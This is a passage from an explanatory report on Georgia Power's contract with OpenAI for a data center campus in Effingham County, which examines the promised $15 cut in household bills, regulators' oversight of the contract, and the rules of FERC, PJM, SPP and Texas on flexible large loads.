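"Downward pressure" means base rates will be $15 lower than they would have been without the data centers' payments. A household's bill can still go up. If other costs would have added $25 a month in 2029, the bill would rise by $10 and Georgia Power would still have kept its promise. Storm repairs and fuel could easily raise bills in this way, as The Current GA (2026) noted.

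Six rate increases in recent years added about $43 to monthly bills, according to *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (Swartz, 2026). The promised $15 would offset about a third of that.

The promise is still firmer than an ordinary forecast. Georgia Power's base rates can't change before the end of 2028, and the company is due to file its next rate case in July of that year. In that filing, it must assume at least a minimum revenue from large customers, which leaves less for everyone else to pay. If the minimum were $950 million and the data centers brought in only $750 million, Georgia Power would normally have to cover the $200 million shortfall itself until the following rate case.

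However, the increase from $8.50 to $15 applies only to the extent that "this and future" large-load contracts cover the 9,885 MW of generating capacity that the PSC approved in December 2025. OpenAI's contract is for about a third of that amount, so other large customers have to sign up too. If they don't, Georgia Power could argue that it owes households only the original $8.50.

Liz Coyle, who runs the consumer group Georgia Watch, told Kann and Swartz that the agreement was full of "ifs" that could still let costs reach other customers, and that its benefits rested on "theoretical assumptions". Georgia Power has committed not to seek any shortfall from households. This addresses much of her concern about departures, but it doesn't remove the condition on the $15.

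The promise also ends a year before the campus is due to reach full power. The utility has made no comparable commitment on bills for when the campus is at full power.

### Where the $950 million comes from

The $950 million a year that OpenAI cited in November is the additional revenue Georgia Power expects from all its new large customers combined, or $2.847 billion over three years, according to WSB-TV's *New data center may use more electricity than anything else in Georgia*. The forecast includes "projected future growth", according to the utility's release, which tEDmag reprinted.

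The equivalent figure was $556 million a year in December 2025, before Georgia Power filed the OpenAI contract, according to the Washington Examiner's *Georgia Power puts new agreement on the table for data center loads* (2025). OpenAI's contract may account for a good part of the $394 million increase since then. But the utility has not published a breakdown, and its December forecast may already have included some of OpenAI's load.

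Households would get only part of the money. Even if all 2.8 million Georgia Power customers were typical households, $180 a year each would total about $504 million. The rest would presumably go to businesses, which also pay for the grid.

Additional revenue isn't the same as savings, either. In the earlier example, the data center brings in $400 million of revenue but saves households only $100 million, because it adds $300 million of costs. The joint statement doesn't define "incremental revenue" or explain which costs, if any, Georgia Power has already subtracted.

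Data center growth has probably lowered household bills somewhat. At an assumed $60 per MWh, a data center running at a constant 1,800 MW would pay about $950 million a year, and Georgia Power expects far more new load than that by 2031. But if the utility has left out part of the cost of its new plants, households would benefit less than it appears. Georgia Power has to file the minimum revenue for 2029–2031, and that filing could show whether it left anything out if it also lists the costs.

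### What critics wanted in the contract

NRDC, the Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy (SACE) sent the PSC a letter with a detailed list of demands before the August deadline. NRDC published the letter, and the table compares its demands with what is public about OpenAI's contract.

| Term | What the groups wanted | Examples they gave from elsewhere | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
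| Length | At least 20 years | At least six utilities require 15 years or more | 25 years |
| Minimum bill | At least 80% of contracted demand, preferably 90% | 75% to 100% | Not public |
| Exit fee | All remaining minimum charges | A Colorado utility proposed 75% of planned demand for the rest of the term | Remaining minimum bills, under the 2025 rules |
| Collateral | Cash or letters of credit | $1.5 million per MW in Virginia, less for customers with good credit | Not public |
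| Reducing the contracted demand | Customer pays for the reduction | One utility allows 20% without penalty in year 8, with 42 months' notice | Not public |
| Approval | Commission vote above 500 MW or $1 billion | None | Staff review only |

The length of the contract looks good for households. The groups' expert witness, John Wilson, warned in 2025 that if contracts ended before customers had paid off the plants, later customers might have to pay the rest. For example, if a $3 billion plant lasts 30 years and the utility recovers its cost evenly, a 15-year contract leaves $1.5 billion unpaid, while a 25-year contract leaves $500 million. The longer contract puts other customers at much less risk, and they might be glad to have the plant by then anyway.

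The minimum bill matters most if OpenAI builds a smaller campus than it planned. With the groups' 80% minimum, the company would pay for almost 2,570 MW even if it used only 1,600 MW. A 50% minimum would give households no extra protection in that case.

Virginia's collateral formula would require about $4.8 billion for 3,210 MW, or $1.4 billion with the largest discount for good credit. Either would be a serious expense for OpenAI, so a utility that wanted its business might be tempted to ask for less. Data centers in Georgia, unlike households, can choose their power supplier, AJC reported.

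The groups worried that a company might escape a commitment by selling its stake in a data center. They cited Meta's project in Louisiana, where the utility won approval for three gas plants. On the same day, according to their letter, Meta sold 80% of its stake in the data center under terms that could let it leave in as little as four years. The groups wanted exit fees and minimum bills to apply while a campus was still growing, as OpenAI's will be until 2032.

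Georgia Power and the staff have not publicly answered these demands one by one. In the joint statement, staff wrote that they had reviewed the supporting documents, met with the company many times and confirmed that the contract complied with the 2025 orders. Shaw said their work had produced some of the strongest protections for households in the country. They may be right, but people outside the process cannot check these claims.

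Maggie Shober, SACE's research director, was unconvinced. According to Winckler, she asked how Georgia Power calculates the cost of serving data centers, and what protects customers if OpenAI leaves or needs less power and the utility can't find a replacement. On her first question, the 2025 rules require Georgia Power to give staff its cost model whenever it updates the inputs, but don't require it to make the model public. The exit promise partly answers her second question, because it covers contracts that customers end in part as well as in full.

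Bob Sherrier of the Southern Environmental Law Center called the agreement a step in the right direction, but thought it exposed problems with data center contracts in general. He has a point, since the staff had accepted six contracts before deciding that the seventh needed a clearer exit promise. They fixed at least this part of the problem by applying that promise to the earlier contracts too.

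### Who pays for the new power plants?

In their letter, the groups also questioned how Georgia divides the cost of power plants between types of customer. Each type pays according to its share of demand during the utility's peak hour in each of the 12 months. The groups warned that if the commission applied this method to the plants that OpenAI needs, households could end up with roughly half the cost.

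Georgia Power can respond that the minimum bill is supposed to recover the generation and transmission costs of serving OpenAI. The Georgia Public Service Commission also ordered the utility in 2024 to file studies on dividing costs so that data centers pay their full share. Without the contract, it is impossible to check whether the minimum bill is high enough to outweigh what the method charges to households.

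OpenAI's promise to cut its power use could make this problem worse. If other customers use 16,000 MW in every monthly peak hour and the campus uses 3,200 MW, the campus accounts for 16.7% of the peak. If Georgia Power calls for the full 1,000 MW cut in three of the 12 peak hours, the campus's share for the year falls to about 15.5%. Other customers would then pay about $11 million more a year for every $1 billion of plant costs.

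That would be fair if the cuts let Georgia Power build fewer plants, since everyone would have less to pay for. If it built the same plants, other customers would pay for OpenAI's discount. The commission could prevent this by calculating the campus's share as if it had not cut its power use, or by crediting OpenAI only for plants the utility avoided building.

A month before the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) approved Georgia Power's latest plants, PSC staff warned that the company would still try to recover the plants' cost if the expected data centers didn't come, according to Now Georgia's *PSC staff tells commission Georgia Power’s request for new capacity could cost*. In December 2025, staff dropped their resistance after the utility agreed to bear that financial risk, the PSC announced. The two sides published their deal 90 minutes before hearings on the plants were due to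 start, AJC (2025) reported. The deal included the original $8.50.

### Lawsuits and a new majority

The lawsuits most relevant to household bills concern power plants, not the OpenAI contract. *Environmental groups sue over Georgia Power's energy expansion for data centers* (Rocha, 2026) reports that the groups asked a Fulton County court in March 2026 to overturn the approval of nearly 10 GW of new generation. They argue that the commission never properly showed that it was needed. If they won, Georgia Power might have fewer plants to charge customers for, but also less capacity for the data centers whose payments are supposed to provide the $15.

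Three Effingham County residents sued in September over the zoning change that allowed the campus. They say the county skipped a required public hearing, The Current GA (2026) reported. The suit doesn't challenge OpenAI's power rates.

Raymond Carver, one of the three, also questioned the PSC about OpenAI at a meeting in Savannah later that month, according to the Effingham Herald's *Georgia PSC Takes Questions on OpenAI’s Effingham Data Center* (2026).

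The November election may matter more than the lawsuits. Hubbard told The Current GA in August that enforcing the new guarantee would take three votes. He won reelection and Shelia Edwards won a second seat for the Democrats. With Johnson, they give the party a 3–2 majority from January 2027. Georgia Conservation Voters, which campaigned for the Democrats, had said the August agreement might be cutting-edge data center regulation, but only if a majority was willing to enforce it in the 2028 rate case.

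The three Democrats don't entirely agree on the deal. Johnson supported the final agreement, saying it offered meaningful protection to households and small businesses. Hubbard welcomed the extra guarantee but had wanted stronger terms. He now plans hearings on why bills are high, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026). Chris Womack, Southern Company's chief executive, is confident that the utility can satisfy the new commissioners. He pointed to its rate freezes and the benefits growth brings existing customers.

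The new majority will have limited power over the OpenAI contract, because later rate cases can't change the minimum bill. But it can raise OpenAI's regular rates, decide how to divide the cost of new plants and tighten the rules for future contracts. The 2025 order calls for staff and Georgia Power to discuss the review process after the first 12 contracts. The commissioners could require a public vote on the next contract of this size without waiting for that discussion.

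A stricter policy could also reduce the promised savings. Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms campaigned on a temporary statewide moratorium on data centers, according to Swartz. If a moratorium kept new customers from signing contracts, Georgia Power might not meet the condition for the full $15. The August agreement also lets the utility or the staff propose changes if a new law seriously undermines it. However, a moratorium would reduce households' risk from new plants that Georgia Power had not yet started.

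## Do planners and regulators give credit for demand that can be cut?

Some planners and regulators give credit for demand that can be cut, if they can enforce the cut. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, connects large customers early if they agree to a period of up to five years in which their power can be interrupted. Federal regulators have told the other regional grid operators to offer services for flexible customers or justify not offering them. Georgia is outside that process, so the decision about how much credit to give OpenAI's 1,000 MW is mainly Georgia Power's.

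### What OpenAI wants from utilities and regulators

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, to consider standard rules for connecting large customers. In a four-page response filed with FERC, OpenAI (2025) urged the commission to make connections faster and more predictable, and asked for a framework that "enables Grid Flexibility", accommodates on-site generation and storage, and enforces consistent timelines. OpenAI argued that data centers that use less power at peaks could reduce the need for new infrastructure, and that "outdated peak-demand planning" was holding back existing grid capacity.

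The idea behind the Grid Protectors Program is at least 11 months older than the name. OpenAI's earlier filing to FERC described a "Grid Flexibility Initiative" that the company hoped to deploy "where possible". But the filing proposed no size threshold, notice period or penalty, and it devoted more space to competition with China than to how engineers should study a flexible campus.

OpenAI also wanted FERC to align "cost responsibility with national infrastructure benefits". That could mean the public should pay for part of the grid upgrades because the whole country gains from AI. If so, the company changed its position the next month, when it promised to pay its own way on energy.

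In its November 2026 announcement, OpenAI said it would work with regulators and policymakers as well as utilities. Its policy paper three days later proposed easier connections for flexible campuses and incentives to cut power use. OpenAI is in effect offering to accept cuts in exchange for a faster connection. This trade works only if the promised cut changes the result of an interconnection study.

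### How a promised cut could change an interconnection study

The customer first applies, stating where it wants to connect, how much power it needs and when. A flexible customer could split its request between firm and non-firm service. OpenAI, for example, might ask for 2,200 MW of firm service and 1,000 MW of non-firm.

Engineers then build the peak case, a computer model of the grid in a very stressed hour several years ahead. They normally add the new customer at its full demand, 3,200 MW. If they accepted the promised cut, they could add 2,200 MW instead, and every later step would start from the lower number.

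Next, they remove one line, transformer or power plant at a time from the model and check whether the remaining equipment can carry the load. Suppose two lines serve an area, each able to carry 1,500 MW, and existing customers there use up to 900 MW. A new campus that wants 1,000 MW would raise the peak to 1,900 MW. The two lines can carry that together, but if one fails at the peak, the other would be overloaded by 400 MW. The engineers would normally require a third line, and the campus might wait years for it.

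A campus that could drop to 600 MW would solve the problem without the line. The utility could either limit the campus's power in advance whenever other customers used more than 500 MW, which might be most of the year, or let it run at full power and cut it only after a line failed. Under the second option, the campus would lose very little computing, but it would have to respond before the surviving line overheated. A fast, reliable cut is therefore worth much more in this step than a slow one.

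Engineers also simulate short circuits and sudden voltage changes, mostly to check whether the campus stays connected through a disturbance. A promise to use less power at peaks does little to help the campus pass these tests. OpenAI could still have to buy equipment to pass, even if it agreed to every cut the utility wanted.

At the end, the customer gets an offer of service and a list of upgrades, with costs and a construction schedule. According to Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a large data center that wants full firm service under PJM's usual rules would probably have to wait until all the necessary upgrades are complete. Non-firm service lets it start earlier. The upgrades may still go ahead, in which case the customer's flexibility gets it connected sooner but does little to reduce the equipment the grid needs.

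Planners separately check whether the region will have enough power plants. A campus could pass the first check and fail this one, because spare room on a power line doesn't help if there is no spare power to send over it.

A battery can even increase the load that planners assume for a site. In CSIS' *Power Access for AI*, Arushi Sharma Frank explains that planners add up the most that each piece of a site's equipment could draw, without letting one offset another. They would treat a 500 MW campus with a 100 MW battery as a 600 MW load, as if the operator would charge the battery at the grid peak. The operator would have every reason to discharge it then, but the planner can't rule out charging at the peak unless a contract or an automatic control prevents it.

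### Why planners discount a promise

Planners who give too much credit for demand that can be cut risk overloaded lines or a blackout. If they give too little, the utility builds more than it needs, and customers pay for the extra equipment over decades. Overbuilding is far less visible than an overload or blackout and can even raise a regulated utility's profits, which helps explain why planners lean toward building.

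They also have good reasons for doubt. Sharma Frank writes that planners will not grant transmission service based on behavior they cannot verify. Even if a planner and a data center agreed on how the site should behave, neither seems to have all the tools to ensure that it does. She proposes combining a binding contract, controls at the site and live data that the grid operator can see. An article in Utility Dive likewise argues that utilities need "measurable and verifiable" information about these sites.

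Utilities and data center companies would benefit from a common set of terms. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, found them willing to make deals but still looking for shared operating guidelines. *Flexible Data Centers* lists "non-firm", "flexible connections" and "flexibility commitments" as labels for similar arrangements. One utility might use such a label for a campus that cuts power within a minute whenever asked, while another might use it for a campus that can decline. EPRI's *Data Center Industry Myth or Fact* lists a workstream on adapting utilities' planning practices to large flexible loads.

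Planners could also learn from Texas. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, can adjust the power use of customers called controllable load resources much as it adjusts a power plant's output. Texas has approved a reform that would stop these customers from opting out of ERCOT's instructions, according to CSIS's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs*, also by Sharma Frank. Planners could then be more confident that a campus would behave in a real emergency as it did in their model.

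### What FERC has ordered

On 18 June 2026 FERC sent orders to all six regional grid operators it regulates: PJM, SPP, and the operators for the Midwest, California, New York and New England. It found that their rules appeared unjust and unreasonable because they did not deal properly with large loads. The operators had 60 days to defend the rules or propose changes, and 30 days to report on how they would secure enough generation, according to FERC. They had to address five areas, one of which was new transmission services for flexible large loads.

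FERC's order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. A flexible load is one that is "willing and able" to limit its use of the transmission system under certain conditions, which FERC left PJM to propose. FERC also told PJM to avoid disrupting deals that customers had already signed.

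This is close to what OpenAI requested, but it is an early step. Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not change any operator's rules or place immediate obligations on customers. According to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026), Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, and he called this "a statement of duty", not a threat.

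Five grid operators had submitted proposals by 19 November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and making costs more transparent (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC still has to decide whether to accept these plans.

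### PJM's services and its rejected plan

PJM has the most urgent problem. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centers, according to figures FERC cites.

In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create three services for data centers that share a grid connection with a power plant. The first is an interim non-firm service that a data center can use until the upgrades for firm service are ready. The second lets the data center reserve a fixed amount of firm power from the grid, and PJM doesn't have to supply anything above that amount. A 500 MW data center next to a 400 MW plant might reserve only 100 MW. The third is a non-firm service that the data center pays for as needed, and PJM doesn't have to supply it when the grid has no room, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*.

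The third service gives flexibility full credit in capacity planning. PJM doesn't have to include the non-firm load when it works out how much generating capacity the region needs, so the customer pays no capacity charge, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. In return, the data center needs its own meter and a protection scheme that limits how much power it takes under certain conditions. The second service requires the same equipment, which reduces PJM's need to trust the operator in both cases.

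FERC settled rates and terms for the three services in June 2026 but told PJM to revise its rules further, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). FERC also decided that customers with behind-the-meter generation should have alternatives to full firm service. Customers had been able to subtract an unlimited amount of on-site generation from their demand to lower their transmission charges, but FERC accepted PJM's proposal to restrict this for larger loads, National Law Review reported. The restriction has a 50 MW threshold, and on-site backup power does not count toward it.

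These services don't yet cover a data center that has no power plant but is willing to reduce its computing. The June order asked PJM to address that case.

PJM proposed letting data centers that don't bring new power supply connect if they agreed to be the first customers cut when the grid was short of power, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan, including the interim service and the rules for customers that bring their own new capacity. FERC found that the curtailment plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

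FERC's June order asking for flexible services dealt with the use of transmission lines, which FERC regulates, and with customers that choose to limit their use. The PJM plan that FERC rejected in October would instead have cut power to certain new customers because there weren't enough power plants to serve them. States regulate the terms on which utilities sell electricity to such customers, as FERC repeated in its June orders, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). The October decision left it largely to the states to decide on cutting power to data centers during shortages, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

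### SPP's five-year bargain

SPP's rules cover smaller customers than FERC's definition does. They define a high-impact large load as at least 10 MW on a line of 69 kilovolts or less, or at least 50 MW on a higher-voltage line. Under SPP's original proposal, such a customer could get a study in 90 days.

If the study finds that the grid can't yet provide firm service reliably, the customer can choose Conditional High Impact Large Load Service, which provides interruptible power for up to five years while the customer waits for upgrades. In an emergency, SPP may cut that customer's power before other customers'. The customer can keep operating during the cut if it has its own generators or batteries. FERC approved SPP's large-load process early in 2026 and ruled on the conditional service by June. In its order to PJM, FERC held up SPP's approach as an example.

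The customer's main benefit is an early connection. It pays for transmission based on its own highest demand in each billing period and gets a refund for service that SPP interrupts. As Sharma Frank notes in her CSIS article, it earns nothing extra for cutting its use when the whole region is under stress.

In another track, SPP studies a data center together with the power plant that will serve it, also in 90 days. The plant can share the data center's connection, be within two substations of it, or, under stricter conditions, be elsewhere in the same part of the grid. Data centers should then no longer have to wait to connect until their power plants have gone through a separate queue.

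Sharma Frank would go further and have SPP subtract a fixed amount of contracted generation or storage from a campus's peak in its planning models. SPP could then build smaller upgrades or postpone them. She also suggests letting customers stay interruptible beyond five years. As proposed, the service mostly affects how soon a customer connects, because SPP still plans to provide firm service eventually. In Georgia, OpenAI's obligation appears to last for the full 25 years, so Georgia Power could in principle avoid installing some equipment altogether.

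### Texas and the Senate bill

Texas requires some large customers to be ready for power cuts. Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, covers customers with a demand of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut their power when ERCOT orders firm load shed, the last resort in which utilities disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout. The law also creates a voluntary program that pays large customers to use less power when ERCOT expects an emergency.

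The compulsory part helps households in a disaster, because a utility can turn off a data center before it turns off a neighborhood. It helps planners much less, because they try to build a grid that almost never reaches firm load shed and so can't count on a cut that comes only at that stage. To avoid building a plant or a line, they need a cut they can use earlier, while the grid is strained but still working.

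Sharma Frank identified a similar gap while Texas was still writing the detailed rules for Senate Bill 6. Customers could not request non-firm transmission service at the planning stage, so a campus that agreed to be interrupted could not connect any sooner. She thought the new rules could fix this by counting the promised cuts in transmission studies.

The US Senate's permitting bill, which Geman mentioned in November, would explicitly let other states impose their own limits as a condition of grid service. States already set the terms of retail service, so the bill would probably matter most for protecting them against lawsuits. Without it, a data center company could argue that a state's limits interfered with FERC's authority over transmission.

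| Rule or plan | Size threshold | When a cut can happen | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's June orders | 50 MW, above 69 kilovolts | Grid operators are to propose conditions | Five of six operators have filed proposals |
| PJM's non-firm service for sites with generation | Related 50 MW limit on subtracting on-site generation | No spare room on the grid, or an emergency | FERC has set terms; PJM has more changes to make |
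| PJM's plan for data centers without new supply | New large loads that lack matching generation | Shortage of power | FERC rejected most of it on 9 October |
| SPP's conditional service | 10 MW up to 69 kilovolts, 50 MW above | Emergencies, for up to five years | Cleared by FERC |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Firm load shed | State law since 2025 |
| Senate permitting bill | None reported | States would decide | Pending |
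| Georgia's large-load rules | 100 MW | Set by each contract | In force since 2025 |

Because the thresholds differ, a 60 MW data center could count as a large load under FERC's definition but would not be covered by the Texas law or Georgia's special contract rules. The differences don't affect a 3.2 GW campus, but they could encourage smaller developers to build just below a state's limit.

### Why Georgia is different

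Georgia Power plans and owns most of the system that will serve OpenAI, and it doesn't belong to a regional market like PJM's. Bracewell (2026) noted that FERC took no action outside the regional operators' territory in June, although the Energy Department's proposal had envisioned it. FERC left the wider proceeding open for possible action in places like Georgia, according to White & Case. For now, the contract and the state's rules determine what OpenAI's flexibility is worth.

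Georgia Power can give credit for a cut more easily because it forecasts demand, chooses power plants and plans transmission, so it can include the same 1,000 MW in all three plans. In PJM's region, a local utility might agree to a cut, but PJM might still expect the utility to secure capacity for the campus's full demand.

The credit is harder for outsiders to check in Georgia, however, because the contract is secret. That also means OpenAI's competitors can't ask for the same deal. SPP and PJM set out the terms of their non-firm services in public tariffs that FERC has to accept, and any eligible customer can apply. PJM also has an independent monitor that publishes its own estimates of what data centers cost other customers.

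OpenAI will therefore find the Georgia agreement easier to copy in some states than in others. It could offer much the same contract to another Southeastern utility that plans its own system. A new campus in Ohio, which is in PJM's region, would need suitable retail terms from the local utility and might also need a PJM service that covers flexible loads without a power plant. In Texas, OpenAI would have to satisfy Senate Bill 6 regardless of its agreement with the utility.

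### Voluntary deals or compulsory cuts?

AI companies generally want to be rewarded for cutting demand. An NVIDIA opinion article in Utility Dive calls for rules that "reward behavior rather than mandate equipment". This makes practical sense because one campus may be able to pause training at little cost, while another serves hospitals or banks and would need expensive batteries. A voluntary program attracts the first campus without forcing the second to take part, so the grid gets the cuts it needs more cheaply.

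Utilities have often relied on payment guarantees instead. American Electric Power in Ohio requires data centers above 25 MW to pay for 85% of the load they expect each month, according to CSIS, and Dominion has proposed a 14-year commitment for its largest customers. Neither requires a data center to use less power at a peak. Pacific Gas and Electric in California is trying a program closer to OpenAI's idea, FlexConnect, which uses cuts in power use to postpone grid upgrades.

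PJM, a grid operator responsible for reliability, wanted the authority to cut power to new data centers first if they had not brought their own supply. PJM's market monitor went further, filing a complaint that asked FERC to establish that PJM could reject large loads. FERC denied the complaint and said it was addressing the issues in other cases, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*.

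Consumer advocates have focused on costs. RTO Insider mentions two of their complaints to FERC, one alleging that PJM's capacity market lacks adequate protection against market power and another, from Ohio's consumer counsel, about the rising cost of local transmission projects. A promise to cut power use would address these concerns only if it reduced capacity purchases or the number of new lines.

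The best argument for making cuts mandatory is that a voluntary program can leave out too much load. The PJM monitor estimates that existing customers' costs would jump if even a tenth of the new load opted out. That may exaggerate the effect, but the problem is real. Companies that refuse to cut also benefit when others do, because everyone shares the more reliable grid.

SPP's approach avoids much of this conflict. A customer can wait for firm service or connect sooner and be required to accept cuts. Planners get an obligation they can enforce, and data centers that can't tolerate interruptions don't have to take part. The approach depends on a long wait for firm service. If utilities caught up with demand, fewer companies would accept interruptions to connect early, although the cuts would also be less necessary.

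Georgia's PSC could go further than SPP. States control the terms of retail service, so the PSC could probably require every new customer above 100 MW to accept some cuts in its power use, even without the Senate bill. So far it has only required Georgia Power to discuss flexibility with its large customers.
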